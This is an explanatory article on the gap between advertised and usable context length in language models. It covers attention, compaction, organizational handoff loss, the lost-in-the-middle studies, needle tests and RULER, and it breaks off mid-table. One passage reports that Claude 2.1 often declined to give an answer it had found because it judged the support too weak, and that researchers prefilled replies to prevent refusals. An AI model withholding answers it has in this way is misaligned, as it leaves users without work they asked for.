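# Effective versus nominal context length in long-context language models

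## Context windows and the two losses of organizations

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. It can take in only so much text at one time, and the limit its maker advertises is called its nominal context length. A model with a limit of one million tokens accepts about 750,000 English words, more than an English translation of *War and Peace*. The amount of text the model can use well is its effective context length. The gap between the two lengths determines how far anyone can rely on a model that reads a long contract, a company's mail or the record of its own work over several days.

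Researchers who study organizations have described similar gaps for decades. An office may hold a fact that nobody acts on, or it may lose a fact when one employee passes work to another. Both losses may also occur in a language model that works alone.

### Tokens, windows and attention

A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes. It may be a whole word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and it averages about three quarters of an English word. The context is all the text a model has before it when it produces its next token, and the context window is the space that holds this text. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares the window to a working memory and distinguishes it from the text the model was trained on. A model therefore has no access to an earlier conversation unless a program puts all or part of it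 back into the context.

The developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents and the model's earlier replies all share the context window, and usually so does the reply in progress. If a window holds 200,000 tokens and the input takes up 190,000, the reply can be at most 10,000 tokens long. The total grows with each turn of a conversation because the program resends all the earlier messages with each new one.

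Most current models are transformers, a design that connects tokens through an operation named attention. To produce the next token, the model compares its current position with each token i in the context and computes a score s_i, a number that is high where the two match well. It then turns the scores into weights:

a_i = exp(s_i) / sum_j exp(s_j)

A token's weight is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the token's score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the tokens in the context. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 receive weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always sum to one, so whatever one token gains the others lose. The model then blends the information from all the tokens in proportion to their weights. It repeats this operation many times for each new token, with different scores each time, so a token that receives a low weight in one operation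 can still affect the output through another.

According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for developers, a model has to relate n² pairs of tokens in a context of n tokens, so ten times as much text means a hundred times as many pairs. Anthropic argues that this makes it harder for a model to capture the relations between tokens. It adds that training texts are more often short than long, so models get less practice with distant connections. Engineers can extend a window by rescaling the way the model encodes positions, but the model then tracks where each token is somewhat less accurately. A developer can therefore increase the nominal length faster than the model's ability to use it.

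Anthropic describes this as an "attention budget" that every new token depletes. The phrase is a metaphor, since the attention weights sum to one at every step, whether the context has ten tokens or a million. A longer context divides the same total among more tokens without depleting it.

### Why effective length needs a task and a threshold

The nominal context length is the largest number of tokens a model accepts, according to its developer. The effective context length is the longest input at which the model still reaches a given score on a given task.

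Suppose a model accepts one million tokens. When a user asks for a telephone number that appears once in the input, the model answers correctly 95% of the time at every length up to the maximum. When the user asks which of two contracts in the same input expires first, it answers correctly 92% of the time at 10,000 tokens, 84% at 100,000 and 55% at one million. If the pass mark is 90%, the longest of these lengths at which the model passes is one million tokens for the telephone number and 10,000 for the contracts. If the pass mark is 80%, the same model passes on the contracts at up to 100,000 tokens.

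The choice of threshold matters because, according to Anthropic, models get worse gradually as context grows, rather than working perfectly up to some point and then collapsing. A claim that a model "really" handles 200,000 tokens has no definite meaning unless it states the threshold used.

### What happens when the window fills

The limit affects agents most. An agent is a model that works towards a goal in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and reading what they return. It runs inside a harness, which Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes as the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls to whatever executes them. The harness also decides what enters the context. An agent that repairs software may open dozens of files and run the same tests repeatedly, and every result adds to the history, so a long enough task produces more text than the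 window can hold.

The crudest remedy is to cut the oldest text first. According to Anthropic's documentation, chat services can manage their windows this way ("first in, first out"). This is easy but risky, because the oldest text in a long task often contains the user's instructions. Earlier Claude models silently dropped text when the input and answer together exceeded the window. Models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 return an error instead, so the developer has to decide what to cut. A more careful harness removes old tool results first. Anthropic considers this one of the safest measures, because an agent seldom needs the raw output of a command from much earlier in the task.

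Compaction goes further by replacing the working history with a shorter summary, from which the agent continues in a fresh window. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model writes the summary itself. It keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, drops repetitive tool output, and continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. The model must choose what to keep before it is clear what later steps will require, and Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can remove details that turn out to matter. It advises developers to start with summaries that capture everything relevant and trim them afterwards.

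The harness can also store text outside the window and bring back passages when the agent needs them, which is known as retrieval-augmented memory. In a simple version, the agent writes notes to a file and rereads them later. Anthropic's Managed Agents service logs every event in a session, and the agent can retrieve any part of the log, such as the events just before a particular action. Retrieval takes time, and the agent has to look in the right place, but a bad choice about what to remove from the window can be reversed. Anthropic notes that messages removed by compaction are recoverable only if the system has stored them.

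### Handoff loss

Compaction has a close counterpart in organization theory. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for the process in which somebody draws inferences from a body of evidence and passes on "the inferences, instead of the evidence itself". *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine-learning-driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) quotes this passage along with March and Simon's example of a survey, in which a mass of completed questionnaires becomes a few statistical tables and colleagues see only the tables.

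The receiver of such a message can check whether it is consistent with itself and with other messages, but cannot see the evidence directly and must accept the message more or less as it stands. The receiver's judgment of it depends on trust in the sender and knowledge of the sender's biases. Suppose an engineer tests a pump forty times, gets three odd readings, blames them on a faulty gauge and reports only that the pump is sound. Her manager cannot weigh the three readings because he does not know they exist.

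Hansen and Borch stress that the evidence behind a condensed message remains knowable in principle, and that people condense it because the short form is more practical to pass on. If everybody in an organization read every questionnaire, they would get little else done. But people also base the next decision on the condensed message, and Hansen and Borch cite the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's remark that absorbing uncertainty can also increase it. An agent on a long task faces the same danger when its second compaction summarizes a text that already contains the first summary.

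Handoff loss is what the giver of a piece of work knows but the receiver doesn't. The term is somewhat broader than uncertainty absorption because it also covers things the giver left out.

### Attention loss

An organization can also fail when the evidence is in plain view. Simon addressed this problem in his 1971 essay *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. His neighbours had bought their daughter a male and a female rabbit, and the neighbourhood ended up with many rabbits and little lettuce. He argued that information consumes its recipients' attention in the same way, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce. Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the reader. Simon urged his friends to work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they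 spent reading it.

Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, repeats another of Simon's examples. A Foreign Office found that its teletypes fell behind during eventful periods in world affairs, so it replaced them with line printers of much greater capacity. Apparently no one asked whether the officials who received the messages, including the Foreign Minister, could handle the larger volume. A larger context window similarly lets a model receive more text, but it does not determine how much of that text the model can use.

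Simon's remedy was what he called an information condenser. A new department or computer relieves the rest of the organization only if it takes in more information than it gives out. *Information and Attention*, an essay on the talk, quotes the two ways he saw to achieve this. The condenser can receive and store information that others would otherwise have to receive, or it can turn its input into something that takes fewer hours to read. For an agent, the first is retrieval and the second is compaction. Both save attention by withholding evidence, which March and Simon's receiver then lacks, so an organization or agent that fixes attention loss this way may cause handoff loss.

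The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who spoke on the same panel, thought Simon was too willing to discard information. In Caulfield's account, Deutsch treated attention as a chain of operations: recognizing the target, keeping track of it, interpreting it, choosing a response, carrying it out, and learning from the result. The chain depends on memory. Deutsch also wanted some redundancy, so that one bottleneck could not eliminate a relevant fact. His list helps diagnose where attention failed when the outcome is the same, as with an official who never opens a dispatch and one who reads it but doesn't act.

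William Ocasio later built a theory of company behaviour on these ideas in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997). He defined attention as the "noticing, encoding, interpreting, and focusing of time and effort" by decision-makers on issues and on possible answers to them. He argued that decision-makers can attend to only a few issues at once and act only on those, and that their situation shapes their focus more than their personal characteristics do. The firm in turn shapes the situation, because its rules, resources and relationships determine which issues and which people meet in a given procedure. An agent's harness plays a comparable role, since it determines which documents and instructions are in the window at each step. A capable model in a poor harness may therefore overlook things for the same reason that capable managers do in a badly arranged firm.

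Attention loss is failure to act on available information because attention went to other information. It need not have the same cause in organizations and language models just because organization theorists and engineers both use the word "attention". Ocasio's managers run short of time and effort, whereas a transformer with full attention computes a weight for every token in its context, however demanding the task.

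### The question for a single agent

Jonaityte and Warglien recall in *Attention and organizations* that, since the early years of the Carnegie school, the group of theorists around Simon and March, scholars have interpreted organizations as responses to the limits of human attention. No one person can attend to everything, so firms divide the work, and people then have to pass it to one another. A single mind that could hold all the material at once would need no handoffs, and a model with a very large context window looks like a candidate for that role.

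On a long task, however, the agent may have to brief its own later self. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. The comparison is imperfect, and the differences could make the agent's handoff easier or harder. The same model can work both shifts, which makes it unlikely to misread the terms in a summary but also less likely to notice what the summary omits, because it has the same biases and blind spots on both shifts. A human engineer can phone a colleague who has gone home, while the agent can consult a word-for-word record of the earlier shift if the harness has kept one. Even before any compaction, the agent may overlook something that is still in its window.

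Testing the parallel requires sorting failures by where the needed fact was when the agent went wrong. If a cut or a summary had removed the fact from the context, the failure is a handoff loss. If the fact was in the context but the agent acted as if it were not, attention loss is the likely explanation. Cases where the agent could have searched stored text for the fact but didn't are mixed. The failure is a handoff loss if nothing in the context pointed to the text, and an attention loss if a note pointed to it but the agent continued with other work. Neither loss explains the failure if the model fails even when given only the evidence in a short prompt, because it then lacks the skill for the task.

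The most direct support for the parallel with handoffs would be an agent that succeeds with its full history but, given only a summary, fails on a point the summary omits. The case would be stronger if summaries kept conclusions but dropped their grounds and conditions, as March and Simon's account suggests, and if the damage grew with each compaction. An agent that works equally well from the summary would count against the parallel. If it works better from the summary, compaction has removed more distraction than knowledge, which is evidence of attention loss in the full history.

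A test of attention has to keep the evidence in the window while changing the text around it. If the parallel with organizations holds, a model that answers correctly from a short text will fail more often when other material surrounds the same evidence, and text that resembles or contradicts the evidence will do more harm than neutral filler of equal length. If filler does just as much harm, the problem is length itself, and the overloaded Foreign Minister is a poor comparison. Simon's argument holds for any reader whose attention is finite, so it would fit his account if newer models stopped making errors on easy tasks but still made them on harder ones. Errors that disappear for good would point to an engineering defect.

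The parallel also requires knowing how large the losses are when people hand over work or read under pressure. Teams of agents allow a further check because they divide work as organizations do. If a single agent with the same material avoids the losses that a team suffers, then dividing the work causes those losses, and the single agent's errors need another explanation.

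## The lost-in-the-middle experiments

If the order of the documents in a model's input changes but the documents themselves and the total length do not, any change in accuracy must come from position. Liu, Lin and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in *Lost in the Middle*, released in July 2023 and published in a journal in 2024. The language models of that time often answered best when the evidence was at the beginning or end of the input, and worst when it was in the middle.

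### Twenty documents and one answer

Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with an answer that human annotators had found in a Wikipedia paragraph. For each question, they built a prompt from that paragraph and other Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens. These distractors were the passages that a search program ranked as most relevant to the question among those that did not contain the answer. The researchers then moved the paragraph with the answer to different positions in the prompt and counted how often the model's output contained a correct answer.

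The lists held 10, 20 or 30 documents. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, 20 documents came to about 2,900 tokens and 30 to about 4,400, which is very short by present standards. The six models tested were GPT-3.5-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude-1.3, each in a standard and a longer-window version, and two open models, MPT-30B-Instruct and LongChat-13B (16K).

Liu and colleagues also measured two baselines. In one, the model received no documents and had to answer from what it had learned in training. In the other, it received only the document that contained the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in both baselines and in the tests with 20 documents.

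| Model | No documents | Evidence alone | Evidence 1st of 20 | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 88.3 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 76.1 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 81.9 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 35.0 | 83.4 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy follows a U-shaped curve, higher when the document containing the answer is near the beginning or end of the context than when it is in the middle. These advantages are called primacy and recency, after the finding in psychology that people recalling a list remember its first and last items best. The model scored 22 points lower when the answer was in the tenth document than when it was in the first, and slightly lower than when it had no documents at all. With 30 documents,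 the version with a longer context window fell to 50.5%, compared with 56.0% when it answered from memory alone.

Only GPT-3.5-Turbo showed the result that made the experiment famous, scoring lower at some positions than it did with no documents. The other models beat their no-document scores at every position, MPT-30B-Instruct by at least 20 points. Position also affected some models much less than others. Scores for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct varied by less than five points across the five positions, and both models lost far more accuracy when other documents were added. MPT-30B-Instruct scored 81.9% when given only the document containing the answer, and 56.3% when that document was at its best position among twenty.

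When a prompt fitted both the short- and long-window versions of a model, the two scored almost identically, so the longer window did not improve the model's use of a given text. With the evidence in tenth place, for example, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 53.8% with a 4,000-token window and 54.1% with a 16,000-token window.

Liu and colleagues tested several other explanations. Models might have learned to treat search results as sorted by relevance, so the researchers shuffled the competing documents and stated in the prompt that the order was random. The U-shaped accuracy curve remained, though it was slightly flatter. Replacing the competing documents with random Wikipedia passages raised accuracy for every model, but the models still had trouble using the whole input. GPT-4, which they tested on 500 questions, was more accurate than the other models but also did worse when the relevant document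 was in the middle.

### Looking up a random string

The second experiment tested almost nothing but retrieval. The model received a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of a given one. The 300-pair list was about 15,000 tokens long. Both versions of Claude-1.3 were nearly perfect throughout, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when the requested pair was in the middle of the list. With 300 pairs, the long-window version of GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 45.6% of the time at its worst position.

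When Liu and colleagues put the question before the list of key-value pairs as well as after it, every model became nearly perfect at the task, and the long-window GPT-3.5-Turbo made no errors on 300 pairs. These models process each token using only the tokens up to that point, so if the question comes last, they have to process every pair without knowing which one will matter.

The same change hardly altered the results with Wikipedia documents. Having the question in advance was enough for models to find an exact match, but not to pick the right passage from several plausible ones.

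### What causes the bias

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace the bias to the causal mask, position encodings and training data.

The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. A transformer applies attention in many layers, each working on the output of the one before. Suppose a text has three tokens, and each token attends equally to every token the mask allows. After one layer, the third token is a blend of one third of each. In the second layer it again takes a third from each, but by now the second token is half first token and the third is one third first token, so the first token's share rises to 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/9, or about 0.61. After another layer it is about 0.79. This increase comes from the first token's position, not its content.

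Wu and colleagues proved a general version for networks that consist only of attention layers. As layers are added, the first token's share approaches one, whatever the text. For a token in position j, the share at layer t is at most

C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

where C and ε are constants between zero and one. This cause therefore predicts primacy, and more of it in deeper models.

Position encodings, which tell the model where each token is, have the opposite effect: on their own, they favor recent tokens. One simple kind subtracts a fixed amount m from a token's attention score for each step of distance. Because attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, each step back multiplies a token's relative weight by e^(−m). Rotary encoding, a widely used alternative, produces a gentler decline.

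Wu and colleagues calculate that, when the two forces combine over t layers with the simple encoding, the most influential token lies about t/(e^m − 1) places back. For 24 layers, that is roughly 2,400 tokens if m is 0.01 and 230 if m is 0.1. Adding layers moves the peak towards the beginning of the text, and a stronger preference for nearby tokens (a larger m) moves it towards the end. In both cases the curve has only one peak, so it cannot be high at both ends and low in the middle.

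Wu and colleagues found that a U-shaped position bias depended on the training data as well as the architecture. They trained small networks on sequences of eight labelled items, followed by a query that matched one of them. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere, the networks came to favour the beginning, with a stronger bias in deeper networks, and no U appeared. When the match was always either first or last, networks with position encodings developed a U, while those with only the causal mask favoured just the beginning. If habits learned in training are the main cause, a model should favour the positions where answers tended to appear in its training texts, and different training should remove the effect.

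An, Ma and colleagues (2024) had already tried that remedy in *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context*. They trained a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on artificial questions whose answers lay in short segments of texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, so that any position could matter. This largely removed the loss in the middle. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, produced the U-shaped curve by training models from scratch on two memory tasks from psychology, one that drew on the whole sequence evenly and one that favoured recent items. They regard the curve as a sensible adaptation to the demands of training, within the limits of the architecture.

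Some of Liu and colleagues' results fit this account. Flan-UL2 has an encoder that reads the input in both directions, without a causal mask. Its performance varied by only 1.9 points across positions when the input was no longer than the texts it was trained on, but followed a U-shaped curve on longer inputs. The smallest Llama-2 model performed best only when the relevant information was near the end of the input, while the two larger ones, which have more layers, performed best when it was near either end.

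*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) instead attributes recency to residual connections, which carry each token's information past the attention step and add it back afterwards, so the last token can reach the output undiluted. Wu and colleagues' model omitted these connections. Chowdhury measured how strongly each of 2,048 positions affected the output of an untrained 24-layer network with random weights, and found a U-shaped pattern with or without rotary encoding.

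However, influence on the output differs from accuracy, and Chowdhury does not claim that the bias cannot be overcome. The two theories are compatible if the architecture gives every model an initial bias and training determines how much of it remains.

### When the window is more than half full

Later researchers often failed to find the effect, particularly in inputs of around 100,000 tokens. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suspected that the absolute number of tokens was the wrong measure. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and measured each input's length as a share of the model's window, from 6% to 100%. They placed a short passage at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text and asked two questions about it, one that a single sentence in the passage answered directly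 and one that required combining several sentences.

The strength of the lost-in-the-middle effect was measured by taking how many points accuracy in the middle fell below accuracy at the beginning and at the end, and adding the two gaps. A model with accuracies of 80% at the beginning, 70% in the middle and 85% at the end would score 10 + 15 = 25. If accuracy was not lowest in the middle, the score was zero.

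The lost-in-the-middle effect was strongest in inputs that filled up to half the window, peaking at about 38% for direct questions and 25% for those that required reasoning. In longer inputs, accuracy for information at the beginning fell to or below the level for information in the middle, while accuracy for information at the end held up. Distance from the end then best predicted success, and when the window was full, models typically did best with information at the end and worst with information at the beginning. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, similarly reports that in long inputs, models often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the beginning.

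For an agent this is the more worrying pattern, because the user's instructions usually come first.

Veseli and colleagues also found that reasoning suffered mainly because models failed to find the fact. When a model answered the direct question correctly, it got the matching reasoning question right 72% to 82% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 35% to 52% when it got the direct question wrong. For some models, position had almost no effect on reasoning once the direct answer was correct.

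The half-full mark is an average for these six models, and Liu and colleagues' figures do not fit it well. Twenty documents filled about 72% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's smaller window and 18% of its larger one, yet accuracy when the evidence came first was nearly the same, at 75.8% and 75.7%. One possible reason is that the developer may choose the window limit, so the length of the texts a model trained on could matter more. Veseli and colleagues suspect that training on mostly short texts plays a part.

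### Several pieces of evidence

All these experiments put the evidence in one place, but some requests, such as listing every payment to one supplier, require a model to find evidence in many places. *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for such cases, called LongPiBench. In one task, the model had to list the ten rows of a long table that named a certain country. The researchers first kept the ten rows together and moved the block through the input, which was about 32,000 tokens long. Then they spread the rows apart in sixteen steps, from adjacent to evenly spaced.

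When the rows were together in one block, most models did well wherever the block was. Gemini 1.5 Flash found at least 99.5% of the rows at every position, and GPT-4o-mini found at least 96%. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with seven billion parameters, fell to 45% at one position in the second half of the input, but the next size up never fell below 80%.

Tian and colleagues found that every model did worse when the rows were spread apart, though larger models did somewhat better. GPT-4o-mini fell from 100% with adjacent rows to 80% with evenly spaced ones, and Claude Haiku fell from 100% to 64%. The decline was much smaller with Wikipedia passages, where GPT-4o-mini lost only two points.

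Most of the drop in scores on table rows came at the first step, which put only about 240 tokens between one row and the next, by the researchers' formula. Claude Haiku lost 26 points at that step and another ten over the remaining steps, which widened the gaps to about 3,500 tokens. Distance may therefore matter less than the number of separate searches. A model can find and copy ten adjacent rows as one block, but it has to find scattered rows one at a time and can stop too early.

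### Putting the best document where the model attends

If a model favours certain positions, a developer can put the important documents there. Yi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Basin*, measured how much attention the words of a question gave to each document in a list, and found that the first and last documents received the most. This pattern disappeared when the researchers merged the documents into one block by removing punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]". Attention apparently depended on whether a document was at the edge of a recognizable list, and not only on its distance from the start or end of the text.

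The remedy, AttnRank, has two steps. A developer first runs a few hundred sample prompts and records how much attention each position receives in the model's earliest layer. For every new question, a search program ranks the documents by relevance, and the most relevant document goes in the position that receives the most attention, the second most relevant in the position that receives the second most, and so on. The model needs no retraining.

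Reordering the documents produced small gains. Across ten models with up to 13 billion parameters, Yi and colleagues' AttnRank method raised average accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, from 42.57% in random order to 44.72%. Sorting the documents so that the most relevant came last, which requires no measurements, gave 43.55%. On a second set of questions, AttnRank reached 34.72% and the simple sort 34.50%. Reordering also depends on a search program that can already roughly identify which document matters.

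### Position effects in 2026

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the 20-document design with newer models and 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the difference between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for OpenAI's since superseded GPT-5.2 and 2.7 points for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model. The difference for GPT-3.5-Turbo had been 22 points. A gap of 2.1 points is ten or eleven questions out of 500, and chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of five positions. These models show practically no position effect on short lists of English documents.

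The lost-in-the-middle effect has not disappeared everywhere, and most accuracy curves were still slightly U-shaped. Accuracy varied by 6.8 points in English for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, and by 6.2 points in Arabic for DeepSeek-V4. It varied less when DeepSeek's models wrote out their reasoning before answering. In a sample of 65 questions that one of these models got right more often with written reasoning, the most common identifiable reason for the improvement was that the model had compared conflicting documents.

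Li and colleagues surrounded the evidence with random documents, which makes the task easier than the 2023 original and can hide a position effect. *Lost but Not Only in the Middle* (Hutter, Rau and colleagues, 2025) found no significant position effect in three medium-sized models when the other documents were random. With five related documents, only one of which held the answer, moving the evidence from first to last place lowered Llama-2's score by about 12% and raised Mixtral's by about 7%. The models Liu and colleagues tested had trouble even with random documents, so the newer models have improved.

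Other tests from 2026 agree that the effect is weak or missing in short inputs:

- *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) reports no middle effect in eleven model configurations with prompts of ten items, or 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. An exploratory trial with 30 items hinted that one appears in longer prompts.
- *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) describes a test that moved a rule among five places in a programming agent's instruction file. It produced no detectable U, although the test could have missed a small one.
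- *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) is an exception. Three models of the Qwen3 family still had a clear U, which the researchers could flatten by artificially increasing attention to the middle passages.

A separate fact-lookup study also found no lost-in-the-middle effect in Claude. The three tests in the list and Li and colleagues' experiment all used inputs far shorter than the million tokens that current models accept.

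### The report with unread middle pages

The lost-in-the-middle effect might be compared to a manager reading the first and last pages of a report and skipping the rest. MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a lawyer's AI assistant is more likely to find a phrase in a 30-page affidavit if the phrase is on the first or last pages. In both cases, the information would be missed through a loss of attention.

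The models did process the documents in the middle of the context. If they had ignored these documents, their accuracy should have fallen to about the level they reached without any documents. When the document containing the answer was tenth, MPT-30B-Instruct and LongChat-13B were still about 20 points above that level. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell below it, but ignoring the documents can't explain that either, because the model could still have answered from memory. The competing documents must have caused it to answer incorrectly some questions that it would have answered correctly from memory.

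*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) criticizes the idea that the middle is the right part to delete when shortening a long context. Models may still use text in the middle even if they have difficulty using it, and if the answer is there, deleting that text makes the answer impossible to find.

A hurried reader skips pages to save time, but a model with full attention does the same amount of computation whether or not it uses a passage. When the context window is nearly full, the model is most likely to miss information at the beginning, which is the part a hurried reader is most likely to read.

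The biggest difference is that the models' problem has shrunk, while Simon's scarcity of attention is permanent because a manager's day does not get longer. With the same number of documents in the prompt, the gap between positions fell from 22 points in GPT-3.5-Turbo to about two in GPT-5.2. This suggests that better training can largely remove the defect. The scattered rows in LongPiBench are closer to Simon's problem, because models that could find a block of ten rows anywhere in the input still missed some when they had to look for each row separately.

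## Needle-in-a-haystack, RULER and NoLiMa: measuring effective length

The position experiments moved the evidence around within an input. To measure effective length, researchers make the input longer instead. A needle test from late 2023, RULER from 2024 and NoLiMa from 2025 did the most to quantify what had been a vague complaint about long inputs. Newer models have replaced nearly all the ones tested, so the scores are not a guide to current models.

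### One sentence among the essays

Greg Kamradt's *Needle In A Haystack* (2023) is a program that hides one sentence, the needle, in a long text on other subjects, the haystack. It then asks the model a question that only the needle answers. Kamradt used Paul Graham's essays about startups as the haystack. The needle was a claim that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, and the question was "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?"

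Kamradt repeated the test over a grid of depths and lengths. For GPT-4, he used 15 depths and 15 lengths from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, for 225 combinations. For Claude 2.1, he used 35 depths and 35 lengths of up to 200,000 tokens, for 1,225 combinations. According to his slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, GPT-4 began to fail on long inputs when the needle was between 10% and 50% of the way through. Claude 2.1 got steadily worse as the input grew.

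The grid showed developers where a model failed, but it used only one needle and one question, with few trials in each square. It also could not show why an answer was missing.

### Why Claude 2.1 withheld the answer

Claude 2.1's poor result was due less to failing to find the relevant sentence than to failing to report it. Anthropic's December 2023 post *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* says that the model often replied that the essays gave no definite answer. When Anthropic began the model's reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", the score rose from 27% to 98%.

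Anthropic had trained Claude 2.1 not to answer from a document that gave too little support, and it believes the model treated a stray line about sandwiches as weak support. In its own test, Anthropic inserted a sentence declaring 23 May "National Needle Hunting Day" into a long US spending bill. The model identified the sentence but did not readily call the holiday real. As a control, Anthropic asked about a line from one of Graham's own essays, describing what he did a few hours before the news that Yahoo was buying his company. The model answered correctly wherever the essay appeared in the input, without any words added to the prompt.

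These results support the explanation, though not perfectly. The clearest evidence is the spending bill, where the model's reply showed that it had found the needle. But Anthropic also reports that the added words improved answers about sentences that did belong in the text, and it gives a score of 90–95% for the Yahoo question, which is hard to reconcile with a model that already answered it correctly everywhere. The added words may also help the search itself, because they make the model pick out and copy a sentence before it answers.

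An official who reads a dispatch, takes it for a hoax and leaves it out of his briefing makes the same kind of error. Nothing competed with the fact for his attention, but from outside the error looks like an attention loss because the fact was available and had no effect. Such caution may even be sensible, since an agent that reads web pages and mail is safer if it doesn't believe every odd sentence.

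Models did much worse on the basic needle-in-a-haystack test when researchers later allowed for the possibility that the text contained no needle. In many of their errors, the models wrongly reported that there was no needle.

### RULER's thirteen tasks

By 2024 many models had nearly perfect scores on the needle-in-a-haystack test, so it could no longer separate them. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) kept the generated text, which can be any length, and added harder tasks.

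| Category | Tasks | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 8 | Find one or more needles, sometimes among decoys |
| Multi-hop tracing | 1 | Follow a chain of variables |
| Aggregation | 2 | Find the most common words in the whole input |
| Question answering | 2 | Answer from paragraphs mixed with irrelevant ones |

In the tracing task, X1 = 12345 may appear near the start of the text, X2 = X1 much later and X3 = X2 later still. The model has to list every variable that equals 12345, and the text can include chains with other values as decoys.

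The aggregation tasks have no needle, because the answer depends on the whole input. In one of them the model names the three most frequent words in a text of N coded words, where the word of rank k appears about

N k^(−α) / ζ(α)

times. Here ζ(α) is the sum of k^(−α) over all ranks, and the top rank goes to filler that doesn't count. If α is 2 and the text has 10,000 words, the words ranked second to fifth appear about 1,520, 675, 380 and 243 times, so the hardest part is to tell the fourth from the fifth. A smaller α brings the counts closer together.

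Hsieh and colleagues chose tasks that most models did well at 4K tokens (a K is 1,024), so that lower scores on longer inputs would reflect the length. They tested 17 models on 500 examples of each task at each of six lengths from 4K to 128K. Like Anthropic, they wrote the start of each answer to keep the model from refusing.

RULER's pass mark is 85.6%, the average score at 4K of Llama2-7B, a small open model with a 4K window. A model's effective length is the longest tested input length at which its average score is above that mark. A model that passes at 64K therefore scores higher at that length than Llama2-7B did at 4K. But the mark isn't based on the accuracy needed for a practical task, such as reading a contract.

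| Model | Claimed length | 4K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | 96.7 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 94.4 | over 128K |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 96.6 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 81.2 | 64K |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 96.5 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 66.6 | 64K |
| Qwen2 72B | 128K | 96.9 | 94.1 | 79.8 | 53.7 | 32K |
| Yi 34B | 200K | 93.3 | 87.5 | 83.2 | 77.3 | 32K |
| Gradient AI's Llama 3 70B | 1M | 95.1 | 85.4 | 80.9 | 72.1 | 16K |
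| LWM 7B | 1M | 82.3 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 | under 4K |

All 17 models had claimed context windows of at least 32K tokens, and ten scored above the passing threshold at that length. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed above the threshold at every length tested, and the longest test covered an eighth of its claimed window.

Gradient AI's model fell 0.2 points short of the pass mark at 32K, or about 13 answers out of 6,500. Getting those answers right would have doubled its effective length. LWM never passed, even at 4K, but its score fell only 17 points between 4K and 128K, while Qwen2's fell 43 and was lower than LWM's at 128K. A fixed pass mark therefore combines how good a model is at the tasks with how much its score drops as the context gets longer.

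The average is also weighted heavily toward retrieval. A model with perfect scores on the eight needle tasks would reach the 85.6% threshold with an average of only about 63% on the other five. Such a pass is weak evidence that the model can summarize a long file.

Hsieh and colleagues examined the errors of Yi 34B on inputs of up to 256K tokens. When decoy needles filled the entire haystack, its score dropped by about 40 points at 256K, and it often returned a value located near the correct one. Asking for eight needles instead of one lowered its score by about 15 points. In an aggregation task where the model had to list the ten most common words, it copied over 80% of its output at 128K from the worked example in the prompt. On questions about paragraphs, its accuracy fell toward its level with no text at all. Some of these errors seem to be attention failures, in which other material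 displaced the evidence.

### From four scores to one length

NVIDIA's *Long-context*, a documentation page, lists scores for a second version of RULER. Three models from 2025 had these results:

| Model | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
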